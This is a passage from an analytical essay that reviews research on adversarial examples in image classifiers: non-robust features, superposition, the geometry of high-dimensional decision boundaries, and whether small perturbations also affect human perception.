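The other experiment of Ilyas and colleagues turns the filter round and asks what a network can learn from the attacker's changes alone.

1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned every training image to the next category on the list, so that horses became ships and dogs became frogs.
3. They ran targeted PGD on each image, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network give it the new label. To a person, the horse still looked like a horse.
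4. They stored the attacked horse under the label "ship".
5. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on untouched test images with their correct labels.

They also ran a version that picked each new label at random. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups such as dog, bird and fish.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
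|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next category's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned the categories from the relabelled collection would learn to call horses ships and then get every ordinary test picture wrong. The network got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing, although nearly every training label looked like a mistake.

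During training, the label "ship" went with both the visible horse and whatever the attack had added. The test images show which one the network learned from, because a network that had learned from the horse would label ordinary horses "ship". The new network gave this kind of shifted label to 16.2% of the test images, far fewer than it labelled correctly. As a check, the researchers also computed the changes using a robust network, whose labels such small changes seldom flip. A network trained on those images gave the shifted label to 65.5% of test images and the correct one to 5.8%, which indicates that it had learned from the visible objects.

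The experiment shows that standard attacks exploit more than accidents of one network's training. The new network learned something from the attacked horses that helped it recognise real ships, so the attack must have added something that real ships have. If the attack had added only a pixel pattern that the first network happened to give weight to, but that means nothing in ordinary photographs, the new network would have learned to associate that pattern with ships and would have been useless on real ones.

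Non-robust features may also explain why attacks transfer between networks, which the idea of tiny scattered pockets could not. Networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common image network, to compute a set of relabelled images, then trained five network designs on them. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

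### A different category more than an unsteady one

A bee can tell two flowers apart by ultraviolet markings that people cannot see. If someone repainted the markings, the bee would go to the wrong flower, and people would not see why. Calling the bee's category unstable would be odd, because the bee responded correctly to the evidence it uses.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an attack on a cat photograph adds patterns that go with frogs in ordinary photographs, and the network changes its label accordingly. On this account, the network's category is stable relative to the evidence the network uses, and looks unstable only to observers who use different evidence. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, and Ilyas spoke of "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models" in Communications of the ACM.

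This weakens step 3 of the argument from adversarial examples, which says that the network's category is less stable than the human one. It strengthens step 4, which says that the network has not learned the human category, because if the fragile patterns are part of what the network has learned about cats, engineers cannot remove them without removing some of what it has learned. Adversarial training, for example, lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%.

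The comparison with the bee is too generous to the network in one respect. An attacked photograph still contains the cat's ears, and networks can learn from ears too, as the rebuilt images show. The visible features of a cat hardly ever occur together with the faint features of a frog, so a careful judge would find such a picture puzzling. Networks are often nearly certain of the wrong answer, and their reliance on unusual evidence does not justify that certainty.

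### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test the paper and published six comments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Each independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment and got the same effect.

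Nakkiran also found that some adversarial examples are bugs and do not depend on useful non-robust features. He constructed changes that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on the relabelled images learned nothing that helped it classify real ones. He then built an artificial dataset, made of images of squares, that contains no useful non-robust features. Networks trained on it still became vulnerable if some training labels were wrong or the network overfitted.

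The original researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They say they never meant to trace every adversarial example to useful features, but they claim that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because the useful fragile patterns will remain. They add that Nakkiran's examples fit the link between transfer and learning, since the changes that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from useful patterns and how much from bugs.

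Goh checked whether the networks could have learned from visible features instead. An attack towards "cat" also makes every image look very slightly more like a cat. When the new labels are random, the visible content of the images no longer predicts them, so this slight shift might be enough to learn from. Goh found that it explains a small part of the result with random labels. He found no sign of it when each category takes the next one's label, because the visible object then consistently predicts the wrong answer and a small shift cannot undo that. The 43.7% accuracy with next-category labels is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% with random labels, although it is lower.

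He also pointed out that the formal definition admits features nobody would call hidden evidence. For example, a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust. But the attack would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would do badly on ordinary ones. The networks in the experiment did much better than guessing, so such mixtures cannot explain the result.

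Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody has attacked the images. It can learn from another network's mistakes, or learn to read handwritten digits from pictures of clothing that a digit classifier has labelled. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the same thing happens whether or not the images were attacked. A mediocre classifier may call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a new network that learns this association from the mistake will do better than chance on real frogs. But people can see green too, so learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that networks use patterns people cannot see. In the experiment with attacked images, the evidence for such patterns is that the attacker's changes were so small.

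Work on fine detail provides separate evidence of such patterns. In a comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer describe networks that learn to classify images from only their finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. Communications of the ACM reports that Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made networks less accurate by filtering out such detail.

### Useful for labelling and for little else

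A pattern may predict labels and still be a poor guide to anything else. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of learning, as the features people use presumably do. They took CIFAR-10 images rebuilt with a standard network, the control images of the filtering experiment, and trained networks on them using three methods that need no labels:

- contrastive learning, in which the network learns to match altered copies of the same picture;
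- masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing patches;
- diffusion, in which it removes noise.

They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original images. Across four training methods, including ordinary training with labels, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. The non-robust features worked well only in training with labels. Li and colleagues call them shortcuts and say they are "not real features".

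The rebuilt images may have biased this test. Each one started as a photograph of something else, and most of that photograph is still visible. A method that learns without labels tends to learn the most prominent content, which in these images has nothing to do with the label. The low scores may therefore mean that such methods overlook non-robust features when something more visible is present, rather than that the features contain no information.

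Li and colleagues' results on transfer avoid this problem because they start from ordinary photographs. Attacks transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. So the fragile patterns a network relies on depend on what it was trained to do as well as on the photographs. This is compatible with the definition of a useful feature, which includes the label, but it is evidence against the idea that non-robust features are hidden facts about cats that any good learner would find.

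### Real features or artefacts of processing

The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised a related doubt in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). He takes seriously the evidence that networks detect features that are "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans", but asks whether these features belong to the things in the photographs or are artefacts of how deep networks process images. Their usefulness does not settle the question, because artefacts can be useful too. A lens flare, for example, is produced by the camera, but it is a good clue to where the sun was.

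*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects the problem to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been "grue", which means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The observations fit both descriptions equally well, so something else must explain why people expect the next emerald to be green. Similarly, test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a high test score doesn't show whether a network has learned a pattern that belongs to cats or one that merely accompanies cats in that collection.

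An artefact as simple as oversensitivity to fine detail seems unlikely to explain all adversarial examples. Buckner describes this as an earlier hypothesis. If it were right, removing noise or rotating the picture should defeat the attacks. This worked against some, but researchers then found others that survive it, using nonsense images or meaningless swatches added to ordinary photographs.

The evidence on transfer also bears on Buckner's question, but it is mixed. Patterns that work across several network designs are not artefacts of one design, but those that stop working when the training method changes may well be artefacts of learning from labels. In either case the network's category differs from the human one, because either the network has detected something real about cats that people miss or its category partly reflects how the network works.

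### Too many features for too few neurons

A recent proposal shifts attention from which features a network learns to how it stores them. A layer with n neurons has room for n features that do not affect one another, because only n directions can all be at right angles. Networks often represent more than n features by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading off feature j then gives

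aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i,

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference. It usually stays small, because few features are active in any one picture.

An attacker can make the interference between features large. Suppose a layer of 20 neurons holds 100 features, and each pair overlaps by 0.2, which is about the smallest overlap possible. If the attacker moves every feature except feature j by only 0.05, each in the direction that raises j, then j rises by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1.0. If a fully present feature has a value of 1, the network now registers feature j even though it is absent from the picture. The arithmetic is the same as for an attack on a linear classifier, with features in place of pixels.

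In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They first used toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making each feature rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability broadly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an image network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activity from a few features at a time. Its errors were smaller on more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. PGD attacks on the images also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measures are indirect and that superposition may be one cause among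 several.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) gave small networks an artificial task with a known correct answer, so they could check that an attack had changed the network's answer and not the correct one. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps between features and compared it with the one PGD found. The similarity between the two ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently, and up to 98% of the time as the arrangements became more similar. Attacks on image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer also had the structure the theory predicts. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not required for it, and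 that it complements explanations based on the data.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts using a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features at all four settings, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of them. So adversarial training might reduce superposition because it discards non-robust features and leaves fewer to store. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones and the attacker's budget was several times the largest value a faint feature could take.

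If superposition is the main cause, step 4 loses some of its support. A network could have learned much the same features of cats as people and still misread them under attack, because those features share neurons with unrelated ones. That would be more like mistaking a rope for a snake than lacking the concept of a snake. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because attacked images contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. One test would be to reduce only superposition in an ordinary image network and see whether a new network could still learn to recognise ships from attacked images of horses, but they had no method for controlling superposition in such a network.

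## How much of image space a network gives to each category

An ordinary network labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, yet nearly every photograph has a misclassified image very close to it. These errors need not be numerous or oddly placed, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a region can fill a tiny share of the space and still pass close to almost every point.

### From rare errors to nearby ones

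Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a flat decision boundary. Take a correctly labelled image and add Gaussian noise, which changes each number by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. So if a share μ of the noisy copies get the wrong label, the boundary is at a distance of

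d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.1 and 1% errors, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

The noise is far longer, typically σ√n, because all n numbers add to its length. Its length is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 numbers. A network could therefore get 99% of the noisy ImageNet images right and still have an error about 170 times closer to the original image than the noisy images are. A distance of 0.23 is also less than half the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, which is 0.5. For a flat boundary to be that far away, the error rate in this noise would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 3.5 million.

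Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. When noise with a length of about 31 was added to a panda image, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is 0.25 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.19. An untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", only 0.024 away, so the formula can overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

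A theorem shows that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of the region where a classifier is wrong, whatever that region's shape. A flat boundary keeps the errors farthest away, and any other arrangement of the same amount of error tends to bring them closer. The theorem doesn't cover the original clean image, which could be farther from the errors than the noisy copies are. Ford and colleagues found one network that behaves somewhat like this, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked digits. It resists small attacks better than an ordinary network but handles noise no better.

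The theorem applies to people as well, because it assumes nothing specific to networks. Suppose people mislabelled one in a billion noisy copies of a photograph at σ = 0.1, leaving aside slips of attention. Half of the copies would then be within 0.6 of an image that people mislabel. That distance is a tenth of the longest change the usual ImageNet budget allows. People do label noisy images better than the networks of 2019 did, but no experiment could show that people are accurate enough to avoid having errors this close.

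### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

People can always dispute the correct label of an altered photograph. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by introducing a task with an exact answer. Every data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere a point is on.

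They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Then they ran PGD along the surface of each sphere, so that moving a point could not change its correct label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

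A simpler network makes it possible to see what went wrong. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. The network is right everywhere only if every α is between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 α's were outside this range, and yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the α's that are too large cancel those that are too small. An attacker moves the point towards the axes where the α's are worst.

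The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that a person would not need a million points to notice that every one has a length of exactly 1 or 1.3. The network was almost always right without learning this rule. Networks can learn it, though, since the simpler network got all 500 α's right when the researchers gave it an unlimited supply of new points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies the spheres robustly.

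Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere has errors at an average distance of at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

With 500 dimensions and one error in ten million, the limit is about 0.23. The networks tested came close to it, so they could hardly have been more robust at their error rates. On the spheres, a network can therefore push its errors further away only by making fewer of them.

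With handwritten digits, by contrast, the closeness of a network's errors comes from what it learned rather than from geometry. Gilmer and colleagues drew a flat boundary across the direction in which MNIST digits vary most, so that 1% of digits fell on the far side. If a classifier's errors were on that side, they would be 6.59 from a digit on average. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A classifier could therefore have about the same error rate and keep its errors five times further away.

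### What the inevitability theorems assume

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes results like these, which start from a classifier's errors, from results that hold for every classifier, even one that makes no errors on ordinary data. The second kind sounds more alarming because it suggests that no amount of training could help.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved several. In one, images are points in the cube of all possible pixel values, and the classifier has to give every point a label. Choose a category that gets at most half of the cube. Then a random image from that category is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a differently labelled image, with a probability of at least

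1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here U measures how concentrated the category is. It is the highest density the category's images reach, relative to the density of images spread evenly over the whole cube.

If images were spread evenly through the CIFAR-10 cube, they would look like random static. U would be 1, and 99.97% of them would be within a distance of 1 of an error or another label, which is very close given that an all-black picture and an all-white one are 55 apart. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a category's images instead stayed within half of its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the formula would guarantee nothing for ε below about 18, a third of the distance from black to white. Photographs are probably much more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

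The theorem counts any nearby point with a different label, whether or not people still see the original object. It therefore holds for any way of dividing up the cube, as *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) emphasises in its summary of such results. People's own labels are one such way, so if people label photographs accurately and keep their labels under every change within some budget, no theorem about all classifiers could rule out a network that does equally well at that budget. Photographs would then have to break one of the theorem's assumptions, most likely the one about concentration.

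People can also look at static and say that it belongs to none of the categories, whereas the theorem assumes that a classifier assigns every image to one of them. Shafahi and colleagues accept that their guarantees might not hold for a classifier with a "don't know" label, since the named categories might then take up very little of the cube. An attacker could still try to push a photograph into "don't know", which would also be a failure, though a less serious one than calling a cat a frog.

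High dimension alone doesn't make a category hard to defend. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to fool, but they proved that the best possible robustness stays the same if the attacker's budget grows in proportion to the image. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Networks were far more vulnerable on the photographs, with or without adversarial training, which they attribute at least partly to photographs being more varied. They call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the results for spheres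 as a warning about geometry, but one that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks rather than all possible classifiers. These networks, the standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. The paper proves that if such a network has two categories and random weights, before any training, a single gradient step flips the label of any given input with a probability of at least 95%. The step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is how many numbers it contains, provided that most of those numbers are not close to zero. This is essentially the smallest change that could work.

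The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layers that don't get too much wider from one to the next, and smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU, the most common one. More importantly, an untrained network's labels don't mean anything, so flipping one isn't a mistake. The theorem shows that a convolutional network is locally unstable before it has learned any patterns from photographs. It doesn't show whether training removes that instability or leaves much of it in place.

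### Static that a network calls a cat

All of these results concern the distance to a boundary. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask how large each category is. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as the set of all possible images that the network confidently assigns to it,

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

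where D is how many numbers an image has and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to c. Nobody can list this set, so they sampled it.

1. Start from random static, with each number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of ln p(c | x), and move the image a little in the direction that makes the network more confident of c.
3. Cut off any values below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until the network gives c a probability above 0.9, and keep the image.

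They collected up to a million samples in this way and measured how many directions the samples spread out in. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is exactly k. Unequal variances bring it down. Variances of 4, 1 and 1, for example, give 36/18, or 2.

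| Network and image size | Numbers per image | Ratio for the network's category | Ratio for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

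For ImageNet, they lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8. A second measure of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that people and networks are "exponentially" misaligned. Volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, so there would be exponentially more images that the network confidently calls cats than people do. They also propose this as the origin of adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

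CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, has no fixed list of categories, so Salvatore and colleagues searched for images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Their captions included "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The sets of images that matched these two captions had about the same dimension, and samples from both looked like static. The high dimension therefore does not depend on how complex the concept of a bedroom is.

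The CLIP threshold of 0.6 is oddly high, though, because photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple caption, and plain static reaches 0.25. The threshold excludes nearly every photograph of a bedroom, so the experiment describes the images that CLIP matches most strongly, not the ones it would ordinarily sort as bedrooms. It is still strange that the strongest matches can look like static.

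### A noisy cat is still a cat

This comparison measures the two categories differently. Salvatore and colleagues searched for everything that a network would accept as a cat, but for people they used photographs from the dataset. People would accept much more than that. If someone adds faint noise in any pattern to a photograph of a cat, people still see a cat. The human category therefore contains a small ball around every clear photograph, and a ball in a space of 3,072 dimensions has 3,072 dimensions. Strictly speaking, the human category has as many dimensions as the network's, and one can't infer a difference in volume from a difference in dimension.

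The participation ratio is not a strict count. It gives more weight to the directions in which images vary most, so faint noise hardly affects it, but heavy noise does. Suppose that cat photographs vary equally in ten directions, with an overall standard deviation of 0.25 per number, and that someone blends each photograph with fresh static. The ratio for the blended pictures is then:

| Share of the photograph in the blend | Participation ratio |
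|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 54 |
| 30% | 560 |
| 20% | 1,900 |

The human figure depends on how faint a cat people would still confidently recognise, which Salvatore and colleagues did not measure. If people could still do so at 30%, the human category would score higher than those of the most robust networks. The figure of 10 describes what cameras record rather than the limits of what people call a cat.

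The figure of 3,060 also depends on how the images were sampled. They started as random static, which already has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. If the network becomes confident after only a small change, the samples are still mostly static and have nearly the same ratio. So the figure is mainly evidence that almost any static is a small change away from an image the network confidently labels "cat". A fair comparison with people would also start from static and change it until they were confident that they saw a cat.

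That result doesn't depend on calculating dimension. From almost any random starting point, a brief search finds an image that looks like static to people but that a standard network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. The network's category is unselective, which gives some support to the description in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* of a learned category as a "squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-members. A CIFAR-10 network must assign one of ten labels and has no "none of these" option, which explains why it labels static at all but not why it is so confident, since it could spread its probability over all ten. The finding supports the conclusion that the network's category and the human one contain different images. It is weaker evidence that the network's category is unstable, because an unselective category can still be locally stable.

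### Smaller categories and robustness

Salvatore and colleagues connect the two by comparing 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional categories, and a similar trend appeared on ImageNet. The distance from static to the category grew as the dimension fell. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional categories and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. For comparison, two random points in the cube have an expected squared distance of 512. Starting from photographs of other objects instead of static gave slightly smaller distances that followed the same pattern.

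Robust networks also produced recognisable samples for some categories. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer samples were recognisable to the researchers, and these were its lowest-dimensional categories, with ratios between 80 and 140. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse, with ratios of around 300. In higher-dimensional categories, samples looked like noise even for robust networks. Nobody had trained the networks to produce pictures or to reduce the dimension of their categories.

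A correlation across networks can't establish that the lower dimension caused the robustness. Adversarial training might produce both separately, for example by making the network respond less to small changes of any kind. The network would then resist attacks on photographs, and static would also have to change a great deal before the network became confident. Samples that move further from static keep less of its spread, so this larger change would lower the measured dimension whether or not it was related to the robustness. For the same reason, distance and dimension are not independent pieces of evidence.

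Some of the apparent shrinkage could also come from robust networks' lower confidence. They typically give correctly classified test photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes most photographs of cats for a standard network but excludes many of them for a robust one. In two cases the search never reached the threshold, so the researchers had to leave those categories out.

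One of the 18 networks also fits the proposed mechanism poorly. This network had 43% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the standard network, but its categories' ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog category was almost as high-dimensional as the standard network's categories, and samples from all ten categories still looked like noise. A network can evidently gain a lot of robustness before its categories become close to low-dimensional.

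Salvatore and colleagues show a causal link between a category's dimension and its distance from a random point in a toy model, where they replace the category with an ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. As the dimension of the ellipsoid rises from very low to 3,072, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and an attack within the usual limit of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7, so even the high-dimensional categories in the toy model are not close enough for an adversarial example.

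A more direct test would be to shrink a network's categories without adversarial training. Researchers could add an eleventh label for static and similar images, and keep training the network to apply it to new static that it still classified as a cat. If robust accuracy on photographs rose as the categories shrank, the case for a causal link would be much stronger. If it stayed near zero, misclassifying static would be a separate fault from the one that attacks on photographs exploit.

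## Whether small changes to an image also change what people see

Step 2 of the argument from adversarial examples is that the changes that alter a network's label do not alter the labels people give. Experiments since 2018 have found that such changes can affect people too. Researchers had assumed for some years that they did not, because an attacked photograph of a panda still looked like a panda to them. Some of the effects found are so small that they appear only in averages over hundreds of people, but in one case nearly everyone's answer changed. The effect depends on the size of the change and, even more, on which network the attacker used to compute it.

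### A glimpse of an altered photograph

People rarely misidentify clear photographs when they have plenty of time, so a weak effect would be hard to detect. Elsayed and colleagues therefore showed 38 people each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. Each person then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The short exposure also makes the comparison with the networks fairer in one respect, because it limits the brain's use of feedback from later to earlier stages of vision, which the attacked networks did not have.

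Pixel values changed by up to 32 of the 255 steps, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. Each of the ten networks used to compute the changes had an extra first layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture roughly as the eye does. This partly addresses the concern that the retina loses fine detail, because the attack had to use detail that the participants' eyes could pick up.

As a control, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to the picture. A flipped change has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the object. Flipped changes altered the answers of networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes on pictures with the upright changes than on pictures with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

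Extra mistakes could mean that the change covered something useful, such as a dog's muzzle. To rule this out, the researchers also showed pictures for which both answer choices were wrong. For example, they altered an aeroplane to make networks label it "dog", and people had to call it a cat or a dog. If the change only hid useful features, people would have picked "dog" half the time. They picked the category targeted by the attack significantly more often than that in all three pairs of categories.

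The effect was real but small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include everyone who worked on the earlier paper, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) on attacked pictures than on flipped controls. Attacks of this kind fooled networks outside the original ten at least 57% of the time.

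Veerabadran's team also showed the cat and dog pictures to 50 other people, who could look for as long as they liked. These people got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The team accepts that some of the effect in the brief-viewing experiment may therefore come from changes that hide the features people need to recognize the animals.

### Guessing the machine's answer

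Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can see what led a network to a strange answer. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in all. They told participants about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers about pictures and asked them to guess which answer it had given, except in one experiment, where people labelled the images themselves.

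Five of the eight experiments used nonsense patterns that a network labels as something familiar with high confidence, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Those images test whether a category is selective rather than whether it is stable. The other three experiments used handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with an altered patch in one corner, and computer-generated objects with a misleading surface texture.

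In every experiment Zhou and Firestone ran, at least 81% of participants matched the network more often than chance would predict. The researchers took this as evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same image features.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this count says little about how closely people agree with a network. Someone who picks from 48 labels for each of 48 images will match the network about once by luck, so two matches were enough to count as agreement, and half of those with a single match counted too. By this method, 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the network. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on even half of the images. Dujmović's team worked out the average agreement instead:

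| Images and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Nonsense patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

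They then ran five experiments, which showed how much the agreement between people and the network depends on the answer options. When the other three options for each nonsense pattern were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other options shared the pattern's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labels a pattern containing a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the other options for that pattern were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network was more than 99% confident of its label when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

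The choice of image mattered just as much. When Dujmović's team used the nonsense pattern that an earlier group had picked as least like each category, agreement between people and the networks fell below chance. The team also made images that looked like static to fool two ImageNet networks, and people did no better than guessing on any of them. Even when nearly all of ten networks gave an image the same label, people choosing from difficult answer options picked that label less often than chance. How well an image transfers from one network to another is therefore a poor guide to how people will label it.

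Neither paper gives much reason to doubt step 2. The closest experiment used altered digits, but it asked people to set aside the digit they saw and guess how else the machine might have classified it. Someone who still sees a 4 while making that guess has not changed their own label. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* one, a distinction that a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the well-known altered panda image, where the change is spread thinly over every pixel.

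### A slight preference with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested changes of the sizes that machine learning researchers use, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the 255 steps, and let people take as long as they wanted. They showed two altered copies of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given category. Because both copies came from the same photograph, its real subject gave people no reason to prefer either.

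There were three versions of this experiment:

- 389 people compared a copy altered to look more typical of its own category to networks with one altered to look less typical. For instance, they had to say which of two cats was more like a cat. They chose the copy that networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than half the time.
- 396 people compared a copy altered towards a different category with a copy that had the mirror image of the same change. The preference was 5 to 7 points.
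- 389 people compared copies altered towards two different categories. The preference was again 5 to 7 points.

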